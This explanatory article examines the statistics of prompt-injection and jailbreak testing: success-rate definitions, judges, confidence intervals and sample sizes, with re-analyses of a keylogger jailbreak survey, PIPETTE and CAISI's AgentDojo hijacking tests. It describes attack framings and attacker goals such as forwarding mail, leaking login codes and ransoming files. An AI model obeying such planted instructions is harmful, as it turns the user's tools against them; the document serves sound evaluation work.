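# Reproducibility and Sample Size in Measuring How Susceptible Language Models Are to Prompt Injection

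## What a prompt-injection test measures and why its result can vary

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that responds to text with more text or, when it has tools, with actions. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, to get the model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's. The attack requires only ordinary writing, and it matters most for assistants that can send mail, open files or spend money. Developers, governments and academic groups therefore test models by attacking them and publish an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that they counted as successful. That rate depends on the model and its version, who attacked it, what attacks they used and how many times they tried.

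Suppose a user, Ana, asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One of them, from a caterer, confirms a lunch order but ends with an instruction that any assistant summarising the message should finish with a recipe for banana bread. If the summary includes the recipe, which Ana never asked for, the injection worked. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, describes a more harmful version, in which the planted text makes an email assistant forward messages to the attacker's inbox.

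The trick works because the model receives the developer's standing instructions, Ana's request and the caterer's email as one stretch of text, and nothing enforces a boundary between the parts it should obey and the parts it should only read. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the model resolves conflicts between instructions through tendencies learned in training, not by a hard rule. These tendencies are probabilistic, so the same email may succeed in one run and fail in the next. Testers therefore report a success rate instead of a yes or no.

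### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Ana's case is an indirect injection, because a third party planted the text in material the model reads. In a direct injection, the user types the overriding text, for instance by telling a bank's chatbot to drop its instructions and write limericks. In a jailbreak, the user's prompt gets a model to do something its developer forbids, such as giving instructions for a crime. NIST points out that an indirect injection often harms the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

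Reports often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Simon Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, complained that people kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking. By his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reprints, an attack is prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text to untrusted text. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison faulted an earlier NIST report for treating jailbreaking as a subset of direct prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) still describes the two as "often conflated" and separates them by what the attacker wants.

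Some of the confusion between jailbreaking and prompt injection arises because the same text can do both. An attacker can plant a jailbreak in a web page, and NIST lists jailbreaking among the techniques for indirect injection. Testers also score both kinds of attack with the same metric. But a good result on one is weak evidence about the other. A model might refuse every forbidden request and still append the banana bread recipe, because recipes aren't forbidden. Much of the careful work on measurement concerns jailbreaks. Its arithmetic also applies to injection tests, but its findings about judges are less certain to. The harmfulness of a reply is a matter of opinion, whereas a program can often check whether an injected action took place.

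### One test from start to finish

A test begins with a scenario, which pairs a legitimate user task with an attacker's goal. For Ana's assistant, the user task is the summary and the attacker's goal is the recipe. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on the public framework AgentDojo that use the scenario as their basic unit. In those tests, the agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

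The next part of the test is the attack, meaning the exact wording and position of the planted line. It might be a polite request at the end of the message or a fake system notice at the top. The tester may take it from a static attack set, which is a fixed list run unchanged against every model, or write an adaptive attack, revising the wording based on how the model being tested responds.

The tester then chooses a model and its settings. A product name may refer to different versions over time, so identifying the model requires naming a snapshot, which is one fixed version. The settings include the developer's standing instructions, the tools the model can use, any filters around the model, how much the model reasons before answering, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is.

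One run of the scenario is an attempt. The attempt budget, usually written *k*, is the number of attempts the attacker gets before the tester scores the scenario. A judge (a person, a program or another model) decides from the outcome whether the attack succeeded. The attacks, scenarios, code, settings and scoring rules make up the test kit.

The last step is to calculate the success rate, which can be done per attempt or per goal. Suppose a tester makes five attempts at each of 20 scenarios, and the judge counts 30 successes, spread across nine scenarios. Since 30 of the 100 attempts succeeded, the success rate per attempt is 30%. The attacker also reached nine of the 20 goals within five tries, so the success rate per goal is 45%. Both numbers are correct, and both are called the "attack success rate". Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*,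 reviewed jailbreak studies and found that many left the definition ambiguous and that the published code often omitted the calculation. Readers of such a study cannot tell which rate it reports, so a study must state its estimand, the exact quantity the test is meant to estimate, alongside the figure.

### Where the variation enters

Much of the result depends on which scenarios the tester picks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) sorts indirect injections along nine dimensions, such as whether the user can see the injection, and each can affect whether a defence covers the attack. The paper also describes attackers who split an instruction across several inputs, so that the agent assembles it while doing its authorised work. A test that uses only visible, single-piece injections measures susceptibility only to that kind. More generally, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with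 Statistical Models* explains that performance on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items, can differ from performance on the wider population of similar items.

A model's output can vary by chance from one run to the next. This happens even with the temperature set to zero, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. One cause is the way a provider batches requests from different customers.

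An average can also hide how this variation is distributed. NIST compared two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models scored about 83% on average. On questions about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent when a question was repeated, and most of the variation was between questions. On questions about logical fallacies, the models were less consistent when a question was repeated, and there was less variation between questions. An injection rate of 30% could likewise mean that three scenarios in ten always succeed and seven never do, or that every scenario succeeds three times in ten. If the attacker gets five independent tries, the share of scenarios with at least one success stays at 30% in the first case but rises to about 83% in the second.

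The result can also depend on the model snapshot and settings. The institutes' guidance notes that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. It recommends recording the provider, the reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on. The guidance covers automated capability tests and excludes adversarial testing, so it applies here by analogy, but there is no reason these settings would matter less in an attack.

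The measured rate also depends on the attacker's effort. Someone who tries ten old attacks and stops will report a lower rate than someone who spends a week on the same model. NIST's taxonomy notes that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could find, and that an assessment holds for a particular moment because new attacks keep appearing. Effort is perhaps the hardest input to document, because a report can easily state a budget of five tries but not the skill behind each one.

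The judge comes last, and it can make the result unreliable even when every earlier stage was done carefully. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) observes that different judges define success differently, so one may accept a response that another rejects. Judges could disagree even about Ana's recipe. If the assistant writes in its summary that it ignored an odd request for banana bread in the caterer's email, a program that searches the summary for "banana bread" will still record a successful attack.

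### Random and systematic error

Errors from these sources are either random or systematic. Random error scatters results above and below the true value, while systematic error shifts every result in the same direction. Running more trials reduces only the random error.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of systematic error from a judge. Two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet on average it reports 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because it makes different mistakes on each. These figures imply that, out of 100 attempts on the higher-scoring system, the judge recognises 45 of the 50 real successes and wrongly counts 15 of the 50 failures as successes, for a total of 60. On the other system it recognises 38 successes and wrongly adds eight, for a total of 46. Ten thousand more attempts would only measure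 the false 14-point gap more precisely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) treats judge accuracy separately from choices about attempts and aggregation, since even a perfect judge would return different rates for different attempt budgets.

The choice of scenarios can produce random or systematic error. If the tester draws scenarios at random from a large and varied pool, the error from an unlucky draw is random, and drawing more scenarios reduces it, but repeating attempts at the same ones does not. If the tester writes only one style of email, the error is systematic, and writing more emails in that style will not reduce it.

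A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty comes from random variation. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the study, would produce ranges containing the true value 95% of the time. This does not mean that a particular range has a 95% chance of containing the true value, because that range either contains it or doesn't. If three of ten independent attempts succeed, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%, using Wilson's standard method for proportions. With 30 successes in 100 attempts it runs from 22% to 40%, and with 300 in 1,000 from 27% to 33%. If none of ten attempts succeeds, the interval still runs from zero to about 28%, so a small test with no successful attacks does not establish that the true success rate is near zero.

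That calculation assumes independence. A tester learns less about scenarios in general from five attempts at one scenario than from one attempt at each of five, so an interval calculated as if the two were equivalent will usually be too narrow.

Many evaluations report no confidence interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a count of over 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. The same paper warns against running statistical tests on the raw scores of a model acting as judge, because the resulting interval would be centered on a biased number. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, has requirements for reporting uncertainty that are not specific to those fields. It asks at minimum for a measure of uncertainty, with the confidence level stated if that measure is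 an interval, and gives full credit only to reports that also state the number of runs.

### Reproduction and replication

Researchers usually check whether a result holds by repeating the work. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions, and replicability as consistent results from separate studies of the same question, each with its own data. For prompt injection, a reproduction reruns the same test kit on the same model snapshot, while a replication tests the same claim with new trials, attacks or testers.

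The Academies expect a reproduction to return identical numbers in many cases. With a language model, that is realistic only for the scoring. A fixed scoring program should find exactly 30 successes in 100 each time it is run on the saved replies, but if the scenarios are run through the model again, it will produce new replies, and 27 or 34 successes would not be surprising.

To attempt a reproduction, a reader needs the whole test kit and access to the same snapshot, served in the same way. The original logs also help the reader tell whether a discrepancy arose in the model's replies or in the scoring. The institutes advise testers to keep full inputs and outputs, the judge's logs, the model version, the provider, the exact revision of the code and all relevant settings. These practices are not yet widespread. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call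 for comments, describes consistent practices for reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". The National Academies report that, in other sciences, several systematic efforts to reproduce computational results failed in more than half of the attempts, mainly because the original researchers had supplied too little information about their data, code and workflow.

A reproduction can succeed even when the original result is wrong, because an undetected mistake will recur. The program that counted a warning about banana bread as a hijack will count it again. Replication offers some protection because a new team uses its own emails and its own judge. The team doesn't need the original attacks, but it does need an exact statement of the claim: what kind of scenario was tested, what counted as success, how many tries the attacker had, how hard the attacker worked and what the attacker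 knew about the model. It also needs the original number of trials and the confidence interval to tell whether the gap between its 40% and an earlier 30% is a real difference or noise. Even a real difference may only mean that the new attackers were more skilled.

Testers sometimes have a good reason to keep their attacks private. Once the attacks are public, developers can train models against them, and later models may score well on those attacks while remaining vulnerable to others. Withholding the attacks prevents this, but outsiders then cannot reproduce the result and must either replicate it with their own attacks or trust the tester.

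## A 2024 survey of 36 models with four prompts each

In October 2024, Benjamin, Braca and colleagues at the Baldwin School in Pennsylvania tried to get 36 language models to write a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. They gave each model four prompts and counted 81 successes in 144 tests, or 56%. In *Systematically Analyzing Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in Diverse LLM Architectures*, they concluded that vulnerability to prompt injection is widespread and that a model's size and architecture influence how vulnerable it is.

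The models had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which was small even for 2024, so the results are weak evidence about today's models. The design is more instructive, because testers still compare dozens of models on a few trials each, and the team published enough counts for readers to work out which conclusions such a comparison can support.

### The prompts and the judge

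The team first tried 50 prompts on a random selection of models, looked at which kinds worked, and then wrote the four prompts for the survey. In the first, the user suspects that there is a keylogger on their laptop and asks for sample code to compare. In the second, the user saw a keylogger in a film and is curious. The third describes the request as educational, and the fourth places a similar request between two questions about brownies. The team ran each prompt once on each model, using a public test page from the cloud company Cloudflare. The lead author judged whether each reply contained code that someone could use or adapt as a keylogger.

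All four prompts come from the user and ask for something the model is supposed to refuse, so by Willison's test they are jailbreaks. They also all ask for the same program, so the survey measures how readily models write keyloggers more directly than it measures their susceptibility to attack in general. Because the team modelled the prompts on earlier successes, the 56% rate is probably higher than an arbitrary set of prompts would have produced.

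The scoring may have pushed the rate the other way. A model that tried to comply but couldn't write working code counted as resistant, and four of the models had fewer than two billion parameters. Another model, LlamaGuard, is a filter that labels text as safe or unsafe instead of answering it, so it could pass every test without refusing anything.

### Intervals for small counts

The first two prompts each worked on 19 of the 36 models, the third on 21 and the fourth on 22, giving success rates from 53% to 61%. Benjamin and colleagues took the increase as a sign that the later prompts were more effective, but reported no confidence intervals.

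The simplest interval takes the observed rate *p* from *n* trials and assumes that its error follows a normal, bell-shaped curve:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This approximation is reliable only in large samples. Ten of the 36 models failed all four prompts. For each of them, *p* is 1, the term under the root is zero, and the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though four trials can't rule out a lower rate. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small tests with known true rates. The normal intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), were usually too narrow. Even with 100 items per test, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

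Wilson's method, which produced the intervals for the earlier ten-attempt examples, avoids the collapse to zero width. It keeps every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, and it calculates the standard error from the candidate instead of from the observed rate. With *z* = 1.96, the limits are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

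The exact binomial method, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses no approximation. Its 95% interval includes every rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of a result as high as the observed one or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of a result as low or lower. These intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, but they are often wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson's method, or a Bayesian interval, which performed about as well in their simulations.

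For a model that failed all four prompts, the exact interval's lower limit is about 40%, the rate whose fourth power is 2.5%. A model that writes the code 40% of the time would do so four times in a row in about one test out of 39. The exact interval runs from 40% to 100%, and Wilson's from 51% to 100%. The two methods nearly agree with 36 trials. Wilson's interval is 37% to 68% for 19 out of 36 and 45% to 75% for 22 out of 36, and the exact interval extends one or two points further at each end.

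These intervals overlap heavily, so they give little reason to think the fourth prompt works better than the first. A paired comparison, which compares the two prompts' results on each model, doesn't help much. The fourth prompt worked on three more models than the first. This gap would be the strongest evidence of a difference if exactly three models changed their result, all in the same direction, but even then chance alone would produce a split that one-sided one time in four.

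The overall rate of 56% has a Wilson interval of 48% to 64%, but that calculation treats the 144 tests as independent. If each model's own rate counts as a single observation, the interval widens to roughly 44% to 69%.

### Whether the models differ

Four trials reveal little about any one model, but the 36 results together show that the models differed in susceptibility. If every model had the same 56% chance of failing each prompt, about 10% would fail all four (0.5625⁴), but 28% did in the survey. The same calculation gives an expected number of models for each possible score.

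| Prompts failed | Models in the survey | Models expected if all had the same 56% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 3.6 |

Some models were more likely than others to write a keylogger. The survey found more models at the extremes, and fewer in the middle, than identical models would produce. If the models were identical, ten or more complete failures would occur in only about two surveys out of a thousand. Differences in difficulty between the four prompts can't explain this, since allowing for them barely changes the expected 10% rate of complete failures.

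With only four prompts per model, it is hard to tell which models are more vulnerable than others. The exact interval for a model that failed one of four prompts runs from about 1% to 81%, which covers most of the interval for a model that failed all four. An exact test comparing the two gives a p-value of 0.14, so two equally vulnerable models would differ by at least this much about 14% of the time. Only the difference between four failures and none is significant at the usual 5% level, with a p-value of 0.03. But 36 models form 630 pairs, and even if all the models were equally vulnerable, four or five pairs would differ this much by chance. The survey contains 50 such pairs, so most of them probably reflect real differences, but the data don't show which.

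Benjamin and colleagues also calculated the correlation between success on each prompt and success on the others. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.71, so the prompts are partly redundant, which a later re-analysis of similar prompts takes into account. The highest correlation, between the first two prompts, does not fit the published counts. Each of those prompts worked on 19 of the 36 models. The correlation would be 0.67 if both prompts worked on 16 of the same models and 0.78 if both worked on 17, with no possible value in between. Readers cannot trace the discrepancy because the appendix lists each model's type and size but not its four results. The researchers had ChatGPT suggest and run the statistical analyses, and the paper does not include the code.

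### What 36 models can show about size and architecture

The survey's analyses of model size and architecture gave conflicting results. The abstract reports a "strong correlation" between a model's parameter count and its vulnerability. But in a logistic regression estimating each model's chance of failing at least one prompt, size had a coefficient of −0.34, meaning larger models were slightly less vulnerable. In discussing that result, the team concluded that neither size nor type strongly drives susceptibility on its own.

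The regression classified 86% of the models correctly, which they described as reasonably good at telling vulnerable models from resistant ones. Calling every model vulnerable would be just as accurate, because 31 of the 36 failed at least one prompt. Only five models were resistant, while a rough rule of thumb in statistics calls for about ten cases of the rarer outcome per predictor, or 20 for size and type together. They reported no standard errors, so readers can't tell whether −0.34 differs from zero.

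Their other main analysis was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It gave size an importance score of 0.75 and type a score of 0.25. These scores are shares of a total, so they add up to one even when neither feature predicts anything. They also don't show the direction of an effect, so size could score high even if larger models were safer. Testing the forest on models left out of its training would have shown whether it predicted anything, but the team reported no such test.

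The survey also sorts models into six types, such as chat, instruction-following and code-specific, but its regression gives all of them a single coefficient, which is hard to interpret because the types have no natural order. In a third analysis, the survey clustered the models and found that the clusters differed in vulnerability. This is not surprising, because the number of failed prompts was one of only three inputs to the clustering.

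The models varied too little in size to support the claim about size, even with better statistics. Of the 36 models, 26 had between 6.7 and 8 billion parameters and only three had more. At least one recorded size is also wrong. The appendix lists OpenChat 3.5 at 3.5 billion parameters, but 3.5 is its version number and the model has about 7 billion.

Some of the 36 models are variants of the same model. Six are versions of Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and some of these differ only in the precision at which the provider stores the weights. Several others are adaptations of Mistral 7B. Related models probably share many weaknesses, so the survey contains less information about architecture than the number of models suggests. Even with 36 unrelated models, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between model size and vulnerability only if the true correlation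 were about 0.45 or stronger.

### Two newer comparisons

More trials per model help, but testers can still read too much into the result. In 2026 Dave Fisher, who runs a one-person alignment company, posted a test of 42 models on the forum LessWrong. In the main part, a model looked up the weather with a tool whose reply contained an instruction to output a meaningless code word. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss models each complied in 80 of 90 trials.

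Size could have made a difference despite the identical counts. The 95% interval for the gap between the two rates extends about 9 points in either direction, and it would be wider if it accounted for Fisher's repeated trials of each condition. The attacks also succeeded too often to separate the models, since both complied 89% of the time and a weaker model had little room to do worse. Fisher acknowledges this, and adds that six trials per condition were too few to separate many of the individual models.

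The same test could detect a large difference. One of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models complied in 75 of 90 trials and another in 31 of 90, a gap of 49 percentage points with an interval from about 36 to 61. Accounting for the repetition would widen this interval too, but probably not enough to include zero. The smallest Nemotron complied in 30 of 32 trials, about 10 points above the first model, and that gap could easily be due to chance.

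*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a tool that finds more successful injections also provides better material for training a model to resist them. On 560 practice tasks with the small model Qwen3-4B, the tool PISmith broke 69% and the tool RL-Hammer broke 33%. The team then trained one version of the model on each tool's attacks and tested both versions on 40 new tasks from AgentDojo. Attackers hijacked the version trained on PISmith's larger collection on 19 tasks, compared with 11 for the other version. That gap looks large but is still uncertain.

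The 20-point gap between 47.5% and 27.5% has a 95% interval of about −1 to 41 points. Both versions were tested on the same 40 tasks, so a paired analysis might narrow the interval, but it would require the result on each task. Each rate is also the highest from the three attacks the team tried, and the highest of several noisy rates tends to overstate the true maximum.

He and colleagues point out that PISmith's attacks led to the weaker defence in three of four comparisons, using two models and two training methods. The other three gaps, however, are one task, two tasks, and one task in the opposite direction. If each comparison were a coin toss, at least three of the four would favour RL-Hammer about 31% of the time. The team concludes only that finding more attacks does not guarantee a better defence. A single clear counterexample would establish that, but this one is not quite clear.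 To show that one tool generally produces better training material, they would also need to repeat the training several times with each, since training is partly random.

A separate problem is that the 40 tasks do not represent all 420 available tasks. The team's adaptive attacks could take around 250 attempts per task, so the team ran them only on 40 tasks where simpler attacks had already hijacked the original Qwen3-4B. This is a sensible way to concentrate effort on known weak spots, but it excludes every task on which the original model resisted those attacks. Testing more tasks chosen the same way would not remove this bias. The team therefore describes the result as a stress test, not an estimate for all 420 tasks, and Help Net Security's news report *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* repeats the warning.

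The 40 tasks aren't representative even of the vulnerable tasks. Within each of AgentDojo's four settings, the team sorted the eligible tasks by identification number and took the first ten, preferring those on which the model had also finished the user's work. As a result, all ten Slack tasks share one attacker's goal, and seven of the ten travel tasks share another. A model with a weakness to either goal would fail many tasks for the same reason. This selection affects both versions of Qwen3-4B alike, so it distorts the comparison between them less than it distorts each version's rate.

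### How many trials a comparison needs

A tester can estimate the necessary number of trials before starting. Bowyer and colleagues give the standard error of a difference between two independent groups, which for two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with *n* trials each is √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))/*n*). A test at the usual 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall short half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call 80% power, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives:

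*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

A tester needs about 430 trials per model to distinguish a 5% success rate from a 10% one, and about 2,300 per model to distinguish 1% from 2%. The second gap is a fifth as wide, which alone would require 25 times as many trials, but measured rates near zero vary less from test to test, so the increase is about fivefold.

By this formula, a study of two models with true rates of 27.5% and 47.5% needs about 88 tasks per model. With 40 per model, it has slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting the difference. In the keylogger survey, distinguishing a model that fails 40% of the time from one that fails 70% would take about 40 trials per model, ten times as many as the team ran.

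These figures are minimums because they assume independent trials and cover only one comparison chosen in advance. A tester who compares every pair among 36 models needs a stricter threshold and therefore more trials. The formula also relies on the normal approximation, which is acceptable here because each group in the 5% and 1% examples would contain about 20 successes. The approximation is unsuitable when the tester expects only a handful of successes, and tests with none need a different method.

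### Significance tests and the case for small samples

Few papers check whether the differences they report could be due to chance. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, reviewed 40 papers, most of them on jailbreaks, and found that about 5%, or two papers, used statistical tests to examine variation in the attack success rate. Even that figure may be too high, because the reviewers describe both papers as using precision and recall, which measure how accurately a classifier sorts its cases and are not significance tests.

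Machado and colleagues ran significance tests in their own experiments, which used 520 harmful requests per condition. Removing a safety instruction from the prompt raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 22% to 31%, a statistically significant increase. On a version of Zephyr, the rate fell from 12% to 10%, but that change was not significant. Without a test, a reader might have taken the drop on Zephyr as evidence that the instruction made that model less safe.

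*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that the datasets used to test jailbreaks are generally too small for reliable comparisons. Most contain 100 to 500 prompts, and researchers often use only some of them, sometimes as few as 40. Even with 150 trials, a 50% success rate has an exact 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 58%.

The paper also gives arguments for small tests. Some automated attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries for each prompt, so requiring large samples would exclude many academic groups. Small tests also let researchers try out ideas quickly, and they are sufficient when the effect is large. If an attack succeeds on 50 out of 50 independent prompts, its true success rate on similar prompts is probably above 93%. But Beyer and colleagues note that when studies use small, inconsistent selections of prompts, later researchers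 must rerun the older methods on their own prompts before they can compare results.

The defence is strongest when the aim is to show that a weakness exists, because one success that the judge scored correctly is enough. The keylogger survey easily meets this standard. In October 2024, 31 of 36 openly available models produced usable or adaptable keylogger code in response to at least one of four simple requests, which gave developers who had assumed such models would refuse good reason to reconsider. Choosing the safest of the 36 would have required far more than four trials per model.

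## The US government's test of one agent, with 25 attempts per attack

In January 2025 CAISI published a test that attacked a single model and repeated some of the attacks 25 times, whereas the keylogger survey gave many models a few trials each. CAISI tested the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which then ranked among the most resistant models on AgentDojo. Anthropic has long since replaced that version, so the test is now useful for its method rather than for the rates it measured.

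CAISI reported that attacks developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the attackers had not practised on, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. It also found that, across five attacker goals, making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four simulated environments: Workspace (email, calendar and cloud files), Slack (team messaging), Travel and Banking. Each holds invented data that an agent can read and change with tools. In Banking, a user task might be to pay a bill saved as a file, and an injection task (the attacker's goal) might be to send as much money as possible to another account. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks,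 which produced 629 scenarios.

A program decides whether the attack succeeded by checking what the agent did, for example whether the money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. But *Render Before Reading* (2026) points out that the program counts a transfer to the wrong account as a failed attack, even though the agent tried to do what the attacker asked. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that such strict checks make attack success rates falsely low. That is true if the rates are used to measure how often agents obey attackers, but AgentDojo is meant to measure how often attackers get what they want.

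A model can therefore score well through incompetence. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker models often follow the injection but fail to complete the attacker's task. AgentDojo can check for this by giving the agent that task as an ordinary user request, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains. If the agent still can't do the task, its failure under attack isn't evidence that it resisted the injection.

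### Attacks developed for the model

The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more robust than the earlier version against previously tested attacks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against it, using a random subset of the Workspace user tasks, and measured success on the held-out user tasks. With the new attacks, the success rate rose from 11% to 81%.

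Tasks are held out because attackers who practise on a fixed set may find wording that works only on that set. CAISI describes holding out only user tasks, not attacker goals, so the attackers may already have practised on the goals in the final test. The other three environments have different goals, and CAISI reports that the new attacks also succeeded in those.

The text of CAISI's post gives neither the number of held-out tasks nor a confidence interval for either rate. These omissions matter less than usual because the gap is 70 points. If the testers had tried each attack on only ten independent scenarios, with one success for the old attack and eight for the new one, an exact test would give a p-value below 0.01. The 81% rate is for the strongest of the new attacks, so it may be slightly inflated, but choosing the best of several attacks is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

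The model and the tasks stayed the same, so the increase shows how much the attackers gained by developing attacks against this particular model. A static attack set is still useful because it takes few resources to run, tests every model in the same way and can reveal whether an update has brought back an old weakness. But Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that developers can easily build a defence that stops any specific attack without being robust. *AutoDojo* (2026), which automatically adapts injections to each agent and defence, found that static tests overstate the protection many defences provide.

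*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem with its own defence, a second model that rewrites each tool's reply to remove suspicious instructions. None of AgentDojo's existing attacks got past it in the Slack environment. After the team added deceptive templates and then an attacker that revised its attempts over ten rounds, the total success rate reached 30%. A scenario counts as a success in that total if any stage worked, so some of the increase may come from more tries rather than better attacks.

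Adaptive attacks also make it harder to compare models. Claude's 81% isn't comparable to another model's rate under old attacks, and running the attacks developed for Claude on another model would probably favour that model. A fair test would give attackers the same time, skill and number of queries for each model, but this would take a lot of computation because each query requires a full run of the agent. For that reason, *SecPO* (2026) uses a static attack on all tasks in AgentDojo but adaptive attacks on only 80 scenarios. Outsiders cannot rerun CAISI's strongest attacks because they are not public, according to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the documentation for a British implementation of the test.

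### One attempt and 25 attempts

In the repeated test, each attack had one of five goals: send a harmless email to a stranger, run a malicious program, send out a login code, email personalised phishing links to everyone the user was meeting that day, or steal and delete the user's five largest files and demand a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25.

To see what these two figures imply, suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

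1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If every goal had a 57% chance per attempt, an attacker would reach it within five attempts 98.5% of the time, and all 25 attempts would fail in fewer than one in a billion tests. The observed 80% is far lower, so the chance of success must have differed greatly between scenarios, unless something made repeated attempts succeed or fail together. A provider returning stored replies could have that effect.

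A scenario with a 10% chance of success per attempt would produce at least one success in 25 attempts about 93% of the time. The average was 80%, so at least about 14% of the scenarios must have had less than a 10% chance per attempt. CAISI does not state in its text how many user tasks it paired with each goal, so some of the variation may be between user tasks with the same goal.

The two averages do not reveal the exact pattern. Here are two sets of invented success rates that would both produce them:

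| Goal | Set A, one attempt | Set A, 25 attempts | Set B, one attempt | Set B, 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 22% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 6% | 79% |
| 3 | 65% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| 5 | 90% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Average | 57% | 80% | 57% | 80% |

In set A, an attacker cannot achieve one goal but is almost certain to achieve the other four with repeated attempts. In set B, attempts at two of the goals nearly always fail the first time, but repeated attempts give the attacker some chance of achieving either one. A developer deciding which attacks to guard against would need to know which set was closer to the truth.

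CAISI therefore also broke the results down by goal. Attacks that tried to run the malicious program had a high success rate, while those that tried to steal the files had a low one. The theft takes many steps, so its rate may be low partly because the agent struggles to complete them. CAISI warns against dismissing the theft attack, since an average success rate gives an unwanted greeting the same weight as a ransom demand.

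The table also shows why a tester must apply the formula to each scenario and then average the results. Applying it to the average of 57% predicts almost certain success, while both sets give 80%. Whenever the chances differ between scenarios, applying the formula to their average overstates the success rate over several attempts.

With counts for each scenario, readers could also work out the rate for fewer attempts. If *c* of 25 attempts succeeded, the chance that a random five of them include at least one success is 1 − C(25 − *c*, 5)/C(25, 5), where C(*n*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five items from *n*. With three successes in 25, that chance is about 50%.

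The right number of attempts to test depends on the application. An attacker can often send 25 emails at almost no cost, but may get only one try if the user notices the first. CAISI recommends measuring multiple attempts where repeated attacks are possible. Even there, a real attacker could exceed its figure of 80% by changing the wording between tries.

### Why more attempts do not replace more tasks

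Repeating attempts does not reduce the error from an unlucky draw of scenarios, and that error can be large. Suppose a tester draws *m* goals at random from a large pool and makes *r* attempts at each. The variance of the measured average, which is the square of its standard error, has two parts:

*V*/*m* + *W*/(*m* × *r*)

*V* is the variance between goals in the chance of success, and *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the random variation within each goal. Increasing *r* shrinks only the term containing *W*.

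If the five single-attempt rates in set A were equally common in the pool, *V* would be about 0.10 and *W* about 0.15. Trying five goals once each would then give a standard error of 22 percentage points. Trying each goal 25 times would reduce it to 15 points, and even unlimited attempts would leave it at 14. Trying 125 different goals once each, which takes the same number of runs as 25 attempts at five goals, would reduce it to about four points.

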